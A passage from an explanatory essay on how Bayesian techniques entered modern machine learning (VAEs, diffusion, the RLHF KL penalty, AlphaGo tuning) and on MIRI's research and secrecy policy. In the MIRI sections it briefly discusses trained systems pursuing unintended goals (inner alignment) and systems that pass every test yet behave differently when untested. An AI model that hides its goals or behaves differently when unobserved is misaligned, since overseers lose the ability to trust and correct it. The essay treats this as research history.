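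The program then freezes the layer and treats its hidden units as the data for the next one. Hinton and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that each added layer can improve a lower bound on the probability of the training data. Their network had three hidden layers and 1.7 million weights, and it misclassified 1.25% of 10,000 handwritten digits. The error rate was 1.5% for the best comparable network trained by backpropagation and 1.4% for a support vector machine, a rival method popular at the time. Their network made only 25 fewer errors than the backpropagation network, but many people had thought that networks of its kind could not be trained.

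Other researchers soon used weights learned in this way as the starting point for ordinary gradient training, a procedure they called pretraining. This procedure didn't last. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 didn't use it, and the 2015 review says that it turned out to be necessary only for small data sets. Developers of language models still call their first stage of training, on unlabelled text, "pretraining", but that stage doesn't involve Boltzmann machines. The original technique probably mattered most because it persuaded people that deep networks were worth another try, which nobody could tell by inspecting a modern system.

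### Variational autoencoders

Suppose a sorting machine at a post office photographs a scrawl that must be either a 1 or a 7, and the two digits are equally common. Its model assigns this scrawl a probability of 0.1 if the writer meant a 1 and 0.3 if the writer meant a 7. Real probabilities would be far smaller. The total probability of the scrawl is 0.2, and the posterior probability of a 7 is 75%.

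Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, wanted to do this when the hidden cause is a list of continuous numbers, called a code, and a neural network, called the decoder, turns codes into images. The sum over two digits becomes an integral that nobody can calculate, so they trained a second network, the encoder, to take an image and output a bell curve for each number in its code. This is another case of amortised inference.

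If *q* is the encoder's guess for an image x, and z is the code, then

log p(x) = L + KL(q ‖ true posterior)

L = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

L has the same two parts as the objective for variational inference over weights, a fit and a penalty. The fit is how well the decoder reconstructs the image, and the penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. Because a Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, L can't exceed log p(x). In the post office example, log p(x) is log 0.2, or −1.61. If the encoder gives the two digits equal probability, L is −1.75, and if it gives the more likely digit the correct 75%, L is −1.61. A program can calculate L without knowing the true posterior, so it can train both networks by increasing L.

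The remaining difficulty is that the program has to draw a code at random, and a gradient can't pass through a random draw. If the encoder's mean had been slightly higher, what would the code have been? The question has no answer if the program simply draws again. Kingma and Welling's reparameterisation trick is to draw a number ε from a fixed bell curve first and then calculate

z = μ + σε

where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation. With μ = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 0.4, the code is 3.4, and raising μ by 0.01 raises the code to 3.41. The randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the weights, so backpropagation can treat ε as one more input.

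An older method also estimates the gradient, by multiplying each result by the slope of the log-probability of the draw, but Kingma and Welling rejected it as too noisy. For example, suppose the program has to estimate how the average of z² changes with μ when μ = 3 and σ = 1. The correct slope is 6. Single estimates have a standard deviation of about 15 with the older method and 2 with the trick, so the older method needs about 55 times as many draws for the same accuracy. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough with batches of 100 images.

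Early variational autoencoders tended to produce blurry images, and other kinds of generator overtook them. Their lasting use has been to compress images for a different kind of model.

### Diffusion models

Repeatedly adding a little random noise to every pixel of a picture eventually leaves only noise. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) trained networks to reverse this process in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. If each step adds little enough noise, the reverse step approximately follows a bell curve, so the network only has to learn the curve's centre and width. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the learned steps.

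The training objective is a variational bound like L. The noisy versions of the picture serve as the hidden code, but here the encoder only adds noise and has nothing to learn. The bound splits into terms for the individual steps. Most of these terms compare two bell curves, and training becomes an ordinary regression problem. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues drew mainly on physics, although their derivation closely follows that of variational Bayesian methods.

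Five years later, as far as Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) knew, nobody had shown that such models could produce high-quality pictures. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, they did so with a simpler task for the network. For an original picture x₀ and noise ε, the noisy picture at step t is

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where *a* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. The network receives xₜ and the step number and has to predict ε. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, *a* is 0.25 and the noise is −0.6. The noisy pixel is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.6, or about −0.12. The network sees this value together with all the other noisy pixels, and its error is the squared difference between its guess and −0.6.

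The program can't always recover the original picture, because several pictures could have led to the same noisy one. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the posterior mean, much as the posterior predictive has the smallest average log loss. Suppose a pixel was either black (−1) or white (1), with equal probability, and its noisy value is 0.3. If Bayes' rule now gives white a probability of 60%, the best estimate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a grey that the original pixel could not have been. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur of such averages. The program instead removes a little noise at a time and makes a new estimate after each step, so its estimates gradually converge on one picture.

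Ho and colleagues also changed the objective by giving every step equal weight, where the variational bound weights steps differently. This put more emphasis on very noisy pictures. It improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17. FID compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. Training on the true bound still compressed the pictures slightly better, which is what the bound measures, but people didn't want an image generator for compression. As with cold posteriors, departing from the strict probabilistic formula improved the results.

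*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) made diffusion practical for large images by proposing to run it on an autoencoder's codes instead of on pixels. Video generators benefit even more. *FrameForge* (2026) builds on HunyuanVideo 1.5, whose variational autoencoder shrinks a video by a factor of 16 in height, 16 in width and 4 in time, and keeps 32 numbers for each remaining point. For a long colour video, the diffusion network therefore processes roughly a hundredth as many numbers as it would if it ran on pixels.

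This combination remains the usual design. *BooM-VVT* (2026) describes the image generators Qwen-Image and FLUX and the video generator Wan as each combining a variational autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoising transformer. *VIGOR* (2026) says that most recent video models work this way, and *PAIWorld* (2026) uses Wan's autoencoder in a model that predicts what a robot's cameras will see. These papers mostly describe models with published designs, and companies that keep their generators secret may do something else. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) says that diffusion has also spread to protein design and weather forecasting.

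Both parts have moved away from their Bayesian origins. Many newer generators use flow matching, which, as *VoRTeC* (2026) explains, replaces the chain of separate random steps with one continuous movement. The program mixes a picture with noise in some proportion, and the network learns the direction that leads from one to the other. Training is still regression on noisy pictures, but it no longer uses the variational bound. The autoencoder's standard objective, as *RoAR-VAE* (2026) describes it, now combines reconstruction error, a measure of visual similarity, a term from a second network trained to tell real images from reconstructions, and the old penalty on the codes.

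The autoencoder may eventually be replaced. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) swaps its encoder for a network already trained to recognise images, and reports equal or better reconstructions with less computation. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) instead reports that the reconstructions often look noticeably worse, because a network trained for recognition discards fine detail. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have since refined the method in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, but according to *RAE-AR* (2026), most diffusion models still use codes from the older autoencoder.

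### A penalty for drifting from the original model

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second network learns to assign each reply x a reward r(x) that predicts their preferences. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies with high rewards.

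If reward were the only goal, the ideal model would give its highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, and that nobody wants a model that can write only one story. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The new model π should maximise

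J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log(π(x) / π₀(x))]

Since r(x) is the same as β log e^(r(x)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / (π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β)))

The product π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

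π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the formula leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best possible model. It also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and traces the result to earlier work that treats choosing actions as inference.

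Suppose somebody asks a theatre's chatbot if there are seats for tonight's sold-out show, and it can give three replies:

| Reply | Original model | Reward | π* with β = 1 | π* with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| "No, sorry." | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
| "No, but there are seats tomorrow." | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739. They add up to 2.154, and dividing each by this total gives the fourth column. The objective is then log 2.154, or 0.77. It would be 0.5 if the model didn't change, and −0.30 if it always gave the third reply, because the penalty of 2.30 would outweigh the reward of 2. With no penalty, the third reply would get a probability of 100%.

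The equivalence is exact, but it is unclear what the evidence is. The workshop owner saw two faulty parts, whereas here a developer chose β and decided to treat e^(r/β) as a likelihood. If a reader approved each reply with probability proportional to e^(r/β), π* would be the posterior given that she approved. Nobody observed such an approval, and the reward model's mistakes also count as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are flawed and that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

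The Bayesian form does have practical implications. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the new model can't produce anything to which the original gave zero probability, and an extremely improbable reply may be almost as hard to reach. The formula also leads to another training method. Rearranged for two replies, x and y, it becomes

r(x) − r(y) = β [log(π*(x) / π₀(x)) − log(π*(y) / π₀(y))]

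and Z, which nobody can calculate for a real language model, cancels out. For the theatre's last two replies with β = 1, the right-hand side is log(0.343 / 0.1) − log(0.379 / 0.3), which is 1, as it should be. Direct preference optimisation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers, uses this difference to train the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

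Historically, though, the penalty is a weaker example of borrowing than the autoencoder. Developers were already using the penalty because it worked, and Korbak and colleagues gave a reason for it later.

### Whether the penalty is still in use

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical of RLHF. Developers are more divided about using it when they train a model to reason, often on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes the penalty, but *DAPO* (2025), an open training system published two months later, does not. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists other projects that dropped it and a few that kept it, with good results in both groups.

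In an experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the penalty quickly pulled the model back towards the original, and the developers decided to train without it. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty raised a small model's average accuracy on mathematics tests only from 53.4% to 54.0%. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty learned to reason faster but forgot some of what it had known and did worse on general tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can be best for mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the developers' two processors didn't have enough memory to hold both the original model and the new one.

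*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the original model with a recent copy of the new one. In Bayesian terms, the posterior becomes the next prior, and training counts the same reward again. Two complete rounds with β = 1 would end at the same π* as one round with β = 0.5.

These results weaken one of Korbak and colleagues' arguments. The researchers reasoned that the penalty must account for the success, because reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while other methods of approaching a target distribution work without reinforcement learning. Reasoning models have succeeded without the penalty. But collapse does less harm when a problem has one right answer, and systems such as DAPO still limit how far each update can move the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already noted that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with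 stopping the training early.

The penalty and the variational bound are sometimes used together. Some experimental language models generate text by a process like diffusion, which makes the exact probability of a reply hard to compute. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses the bound in place of that probability and also uses it to calculate the penalty.

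### Tuning AlphaGo

Probabilistic methods can also help engineers build a system without becoming part of it. The tree search in DeepMind's AlphaGo had many settings, such as how much to explore unfamiliar moves. DeepMind tuned them with Bayesian optimization (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018, *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*).

At first the team tested one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value. Each value took about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. It would also have missed values that worked only in combination.

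Bayesian optimisation begins with a prior over the unknown function that relates the settings to the win rate. The team used a Gaussian process, one of the priors over curves on which Müller and colleagues first tested their networks. After each batch of games, the program updates the posterior and tries the settings with the highest expected improvement,

EI = E[max(f − f*, 0)]

where f is the uncertain win rate of a candidate and f* is the rate to beat. Suppose f* is 58%. One candidate will almost certainly win 59% of its games, an expected improvement of 1 point. Another is equally likely to win 50% or 64%. Its average is only 57%, but its expected improvement is ½ × 6 = 3 points, so the program tries it first. Because the model allowed for chance in the results, the team could play 50 games per candidate instead of 1,000.

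Before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against an untuned version from 50% to 66.5%. According to the detailed results, this headline gain came from dividing thinking time better between moves. Two rounds of tuning the search itself raised the rate to 63.2% and 64.4%. The gains accumulated over many versions and were larger for the fast players that generated training data. AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one, but nobody knows whether it would have done so without the tuning, since games against itself are an imperfect guide to games against a person.

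The tuning influenced the design too. AlphaGo judged positions partly with a neural network and partly by playing quick simulated games to the end. Over the course of the project, the optimiser gave the network more weight, and the team eventually abandoned the simulated games. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation also tuned the settings of AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, and that AlphaZero reused those settings. It still lists the method among the well-known ways to tune such systems.

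### What the adopted techniques have in common

Gradient descent can train a variational autoencoder, a diffusion model and a language model with a penalty in its objective, because a program can estimate the slope of each objective. The slope is harder to estimate for language models because a word is a discrete choice, so the reparameterisation trick doesn't apply. Developers generally rely instead on the noisy kind of estimator that Kingma and Welling rejected. They reduce the noise by generating several answers to the same question and subtracting the average reward from each answer's reward.

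The computation and memory these techniques need also grow slowly with the size of the network. A training step for a diffusion model takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and the penalty requires a second copy of the language model. By contrast, the Laplace approximation needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights. None of the three techniques requires anyone to specify the parts of a picture or a sentence, as BPL's designers did with pen strokes.

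Deep belief networks also learned their own hidden causes, but contrastive divergence trained them one layer at a time, using only an approximate gradient. Once backpropagation could train all the layers together, researchers had little reason to keep using contrastive divergence.

Bayesian optimisation is a clear counterexample to any rule that selects only techniques that can run inside a large network. DeepMind chose it to tune AlphaGo partly because the win rate is not differentiable. People wrote the formulas whose settings it tuned, including the one for thinking time. The standard calculation for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials, but the method was practical because AlphaGo had only three to ten settings to tune at once and a few hundred trials were enough, however many weights the neural networks had.

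The rule would also allow techniques that developers have mostly ignored, such as training with a distribution over the weights. This worked for GPT-2, but developers of large language models generally still don't use it.

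## How MIRI's expectations shaped what it kept secret

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had to decide whether an idea was dangerous before anyone had built anything with it, and the answer depended on what its researchers expected general AI to be like. They had no test like the one available to DeepMind, which could check whether Bayesian optimisation improved AlphaGo by playing games and counting the wins. The common summary that MIRI's researchers bet on Bayesian AI and lost is at best half true.

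### Yudkowsky on Bayes and neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded MIRI in 2000. He later wrote hundreds of essays, many about Bayes' rule as a guide to clear thinking.

He was rude about neural networks. In a 2008 essay he complained that people still thought of them as a revolutionary idea after thirty years of marketing. He pointed out that they had not yet produced real AI, though he added that this failure alone proved nothing. He was mainly attacking the argument that a network must become intelligent because it is parallel and complicated like a brain. He clearly didn't expect much from neural networks, but he didn't predict that they would never work.

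He also thought any ad hoc method that worked would turn out to have Bayesian structure. One of his examples uses the imaginary objects in *Neural Categories*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. "Bleggs" are typically furry, blue, egg-shaped objects that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are typically smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow. The task is to build a network that predicts an object's unobserved characteristics from its observed ones.

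Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common. Blue objects make up 90% of bleggs and 10% of rubes, and egg-shaped objects make up 80% of bleggs and 20% of rubes. If colour and shape are independent within each kind, the probability that a blue egg is a blegg is

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97

Statisticians call this method naive Bayes, because the independence assumption is rarely quite true.

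A single unit of a neural network can do the same calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get z, and outputs 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function that the café owner used to forecast her ice cream sales. Here, blue and egg-shaped count as +1, and red and cube-shaped as −1. Colour has a weight of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, and shape has a weight of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. For a blue egg, z is 3.58 and the output is again 0.97. Yudkowsky guessed that logistic units worked so well partly because they let the algorithm "sneak in a little Bayesian reasoning while the designers aren't looking".

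The equivalence is exact, but the guess has held up less well. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 used a simpler unit, which outputs zero when its total is negative and the total itself otherwise. Later designers also mostly dropped the logistic function from the inner layers. Language models still use a version of it for more than two options at the very end, to turn scores into probabilities for the next token. A well-adjusted unit would agree with naive Bayes, but that doesn't show how to adjust millions of units together.

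### The October 2013 conversation

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of a meeting in October 2013. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, defended the group's strategy. The critics were Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran the funder Open Philanthropy; Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

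Yudkowsky recalled that people had once admired neural networks, in his view, because nobody understood them. Steinhardt remarked that neural networks were still around. Yudkowsky asked, "They're still there but they lost, right?", and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around".

Yudkowsky may have meant only that the mystique had lost. He replied that deep belief networks were different because researchers looked at the units in the middle to see what categories the network was forming. He thought people now wanted methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. Even so, Yudkowsky misjudged where the field was going. The network that won at ImageNet a year earlier had not used the training method of deep belief networks, and the field then moved towards much larger networks whose internals were harder to understand.

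Another claim he made in the same conversation was much more accurate. He said that AI researchers first look for algorithms that work and only then try to make them transparent, and that if this proves hard, they give up on transparency and use the algorithms anyway. This is a fair description of how companies came to release language models.

He also expected commercial AI to stay well below the human level of abstraction, which now looks wrong, and doubted that it would develop smoothly into something far more intelligent. Steinhardt had expected companies to keep finding better ways of telling AI systems what people want, because they would need them to sell more complicated products. Developers fine-tune language models using human comparisons, which is roughly that kind of method, though far from a complete solution.

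### How AGI would arrive and how to build a safe one

Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI (artificial general intelligence) was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. This was a good forecast, although language models turned out to be more uniform than the word suggests. The route he described is not especially Bayesian. Yudkowsky likewise thought a dangerous AI could start out as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with definite goals.

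His enthusiasm for Bayesian networks related to the separate question of how to build what MIRI called Friendly AI, a system whose goals would stay good for humanity even as it became far more intelligent than people. He expected such a system to help design its own successors, and any redesign might damage its goals. If each redesign had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the goals would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. He therefore wanted the process by which the system changed itself to be as reliable as a mathematical proof.

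But he considered logic poorly suited to the world outside the machine, where hardly anything is certain. He preferred Bayesian networks and relational probabilistic models, which extend those networks to objects and the relations between them. The proofs would then be about the program's reasoning. Someone could prove that a program correctly calculates a probability of 56% from the engineer's ten numbers, even though nobody could prove that the customer's printer cable was loose. Yudkowsky admitted that full Bayesian updating was intractable, and that even a proof about an approximation might be unachievable.

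He treated beliefs and goals differently because reality "bites back" at false beliefs. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon notice its mistake or stop working. But if an error changes a tenth of its goals, the AI will find no evidence in the world that something is wrong, even though the other nine-tenths are unchanged.

This also explains why Yudkowsky had no general objection to neural networks. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that Google had built by statistical learning. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, as long as it only reported what it saw. He was nervous about a learned component choosing the AI's actions, and more nervous about one controlling how the AI modified itself. He also said he would worry much more about existing algorithms if they ran on a computer the size of the moon.

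The critics doubted that anyone could, or needed to, build in safety from the ground up. Steinhardt thought MIRI relied on a picture of AI as a maximiser of expected utility, which he considered a bad framework. He wanted statistical guarantees of good behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that 10,000 successful tests are little evidence of how a system will behave after it has become much more powerful. Karnofsky argued that the problem was too hard to solve by theory alone, and that researchers would do much better once they had more advanced AI to experiment on.

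Karnofsky's view fits what happened next, since safety researchers now do much of their work on existing models. But experiments may still not be enough. Yudkowsky worried about systems that pass every test and then behave differently in circumstances nobody could test, and an experiment on a weaker system can't rule this out.

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, kept the same two questions apart. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), he wrote that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He agreed with his critics that, by default, people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned, but disagreed about how dangerous this would be and how much anyone could do about it. In particular, he thought basic research could change which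 kind of AI came first more easily than his critics believed.

That belief links the preference to the forecast. A small nonprofit can make a safer kind of AI arrive first only if theoretical ideas can greatly speed up a design. If they can, others might be able to use the same ideas.

### Why research on safe AI seemed dangerous

In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser told the critics that much of the dispute was about whether to work on the problem in public. He said somebody would use knowledge of Friendly AI to build AGI. Yudkowsky added that only about 10% of the work on Friendly AI concerned its goals, and that the other 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard.

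Suppose a Friendly AI requires ten discoveries, one about goals and nine about reasoning. A group that publishes each discovery will eventually give its rivals the nine about reasoning. Rivals who don't care about goals need only those nine, so they will finish first. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he couldn't picture everybody knowing how to build a Friendly AI unless somebody had known how to build AGI five years earlier.

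The weak point is the assumption that rivals need the same nine discoveries. If Muehlhauser was right about the kluge, they could do without most of the rigour MIRI wanted. His forecast and his worry are compatible only if ideas developed for a rigorous design would also help someone building a clumsy one. So the danger depended mostly on whether those ideas would transfer, as it did for the sceptical researcher in the first section's invented case.

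The worry also depended on how AI makes progress. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky said that AI is a software problem and that nobody can predict its arrival from the growth of computing power. One paper could bring AGI years closer if only a few insights are missing, but very few papers could if the main ingredients are chips, data and money. LeCun and colleagues leaned towards the second view in 2015. Ideas and resources have both mattered, since the transformer was an idea, but it took enormous amounts of computing to show how much it could do.

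Horgan also asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world. He imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where people could study parts of the AGI problem without the publication of their work "automatically moving us closer to the end of ...".

In 2013 this worry extended well beyond AI research. Amodei said he had heard Yudkowsky suggest that making scientists more honest could be harmful, because AI would then advance faster relative to Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered that this was a harder case to make than some others, though he admitted mixed feelings about news of academic growth. The argument is consistent but hard to limit, because almost anything that makes researchers more productive could speed up AI.

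Karnofsky suggested looking at how people had developed other dangerous technologies, and expected people to become careful and cooperative once they recognised a danger. Yudkowsky thought governments could understand the risks of biotechnology, but probably not those of AI. Neither had much evidence about AI itself, because hardly anyone in 2013 thought a dangerous system was close.

### Logical induction

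MIRI nevertheless published a good deal of theory. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues released MIRI's best-known technical result, logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

Ordinary probability theory has trouble with these. Nobody has calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so a sensible person would say there is a 10% chance that it is a 5. But the digit follows from arithmetic, and under the rules of probability, everything that follows from one's assumptions has a probability of 1. A strictly coherent reasoner must therefore already know the digit. Solomonoff induction doesn't help. Soares points out that when its hypotheses are about logical sentences, it treats the infinitely many axioms of ordinary arithmetic as independent, so it assigns zero probability to all of them being true.

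MIRI had two partial solutions. One kept probabilities consistent with the logical relations between claims, so the probabilities of "the digit is 3" and "the digit is 5" could never add up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, so after seeing enough digits it would assign 3 and 5 equal probabilities. The simplest methods for doing these two things conflicted, but Garrabrant and his colleagues found a way to do both.

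"Logical Induction" starts from a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. It describes a market where a share in a claim pays $1 if somebody proves the claim, and it treats the prices as probabilities. Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell within a reasonable amount of computing time. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

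Suppose the market charges 30 cents for "this digit is 5" on digit after digit. A trader could sell one share each time and pay out $1 for about one digit in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. The profits would grow without limit, so the price must settle near 10 cents. If a trader discovers a fast way to calculate the digits, the prices must move towards 0 or $1. And if the prices of "3" and "5" for the same digit add up to $1.20, a trader can sell both for a sure profit of at least 20 cents, because at most one of them will pay.

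Logical induction relaxes the classical argument's requirement that nobody, however clever, could ever exploit the reasoner. It requires only that no trader with limited computing time can do so forever, which a reasoner can achieve while still working out the mathematics.

This idea is beautiful but impractical. Soares wrote that MIRI wanted to generalise ideal Bayesian reasoning to questions about computer programs and was "not looking for practical algorithms". When a reviewer complained about the running time of one of the two earlier methods, Soares replied that to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. A doubly exponential method might need 2^(2^n) steps for a problem of size n, which is about 10³⁰⁸ steps when n = 10.

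Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the staff still "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before they released it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. They had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how to choose when other agents can predict one's choice, and Salamon thought that case was even more extreme.

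The question was reasonable, though the check seems excessive now. People who don't care about safety can also use theorems about better reasoning. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had said that the guarantee of the earlier method for respecting logical relations seemed to concern how strong a reasoner was, rather than how safe.

### Did any of it reach AI developers?

No leading AI system is known to use logical induction. Language models improved at mathematics because developers trained them on mathematical text and then rewarded them for correct answers, which doesn't require a theory of logical uncertainty. The published training methods for DeepSeek-V4, for instance, contain nothing like Garrabrant's traders. The paper may have influenced someone's thinking, but there is no good example of this.

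Soares had contrasted MIRI's aims with those of two practical pieces of work, Pearl's message passing and Kingma and Welling's variational autoencoder. Engineers used both in large systems. He correctly saw that MIRI's probabilistic research was different from the kind engineers could use, and that difference was evidence that MIRI's papers carried little capability risk.

One precedent supports the opposite view. In a 2015 defence of its approach, MIRI argued that researchers should first learn how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, and 46 years later IBM's Deep Blue played well enough to challenge the world champion while searching only a tiny part of the possibilities. MIRI added that DeepMind's founders had named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four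 signs that it was time to start working on AGI.

MIRI meant this as praise for theory, but it is also an example of the danger MIRI feared. Nobody at DeepMind ran AIXI, yet if the founders' account is right, the theory helped persuade them that AGI was a problem people could work on, and their company then sped up the whole field. Deep belief networks had encouraged researchers in much the same way.

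The MIRI publication that clearly did reach AI companies was about gradient descent. In 2018 MIRI listed a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, "The Inner Alignment Problem", which appeared under a different title in 2019. It warned that training a network towards one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Soares illustrates the problem with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. Safety researchers at AI companies adopted much of the paper's vocabulary, and Hubinger later went to work at Anthropic. The paper was useful because it concerned the kind of system that companies were building, but it did not show them how to make that system stronger.

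### Nondisclosure by default

MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside its older theoretical work. The following November, Soares described them in general terms. The most ambitious was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. He wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start, so that people could see what the system was doing and direct it. Much of the code was in the programming language Haskell.

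Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes MIRI's new policy that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result because it expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall, although MIRI continued to publish some of its older kind of work.

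This reversed the burden of proof. Logical induction was checked for danger before publication, whereas a similar result in 2019 would have needed a positive reason to be published. MIRI also had reasons for secrecy that had little to do with which kind of AI would succeed. It wanted its staff to think freely, without having to decide at each step whether an idea would be safe to share.

Soares's description of the research makes the capability risk hard to judge. He said the new methods weren't meant to compete with machine learning on speed or convenience and wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in them. This suggests little danger, but he was looking for a method that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, and a successful one could have been among the most important discoveries in the history of AI.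 Other people might then have made it fast, as they did with neural networks.

So the policy makes most sense as a precaution against an unlikely success. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the research had a 5% chance of producing such a method, and that publishing the method would have had a 50% chance of making dangerous systems arrive sooner. The risk from publishing everything would be 2.5%, nearly all of it from the few results that worked. Researchers often can't tell until much later which of their ideas have failed, so it would have been hard to publish only the failures.

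Accepting this argument requires believing that a small group might find a rival to gradient descent, but not that AGI would be Bayesian. MIRI's leaders thought they had a chance of finding one. They were also in a hurry. Soares was alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing, and he thought an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to make safe.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to take this step, because others could learn from the consequences.

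### What became of the secret research

In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the new directions, the research its leaders had been most excited about. They were turning much of their attention to finding more promising approaches. By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past research efforts to make AI safe had failed, and neither knew of a new direction worth their own time. A colleague said the work had produced some results, but too slowly given how soon they expected AGI. A few MIRI researchers carried on with the older programmes.

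The organisation also became more open and began releasing internal documents, including one from 2017 that it had long meant to publish. It did this partly because the two men now had fewer other uses for their time. It later turned mainly to warning the public and governments about AI.

The secrecy probably did little to serve its purpose, because if the research didn't work, there was no powerful new method to keep from anyone. The policy may still have been sensible, as fire insurance is in a year without a fire, but MIRI's experience is poor evidence that secrecy prevents harm.

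The harm from secrecy is just as hard to measure. Outside mathematicians couldn't find errors in work they hadn't seen, and later researchers can't tell which approaches MIRI tried or why they failed. Somebody may now be spending years on an idea MIRI abandoned in 2019. On the other hand, most outsiders would probably have ignored unfinished Haskell code. Clark had hoped the experiment would generate data, but a policy of not disclosing results also conceals most of the data on whether the policy was good.

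### Bayes as a law

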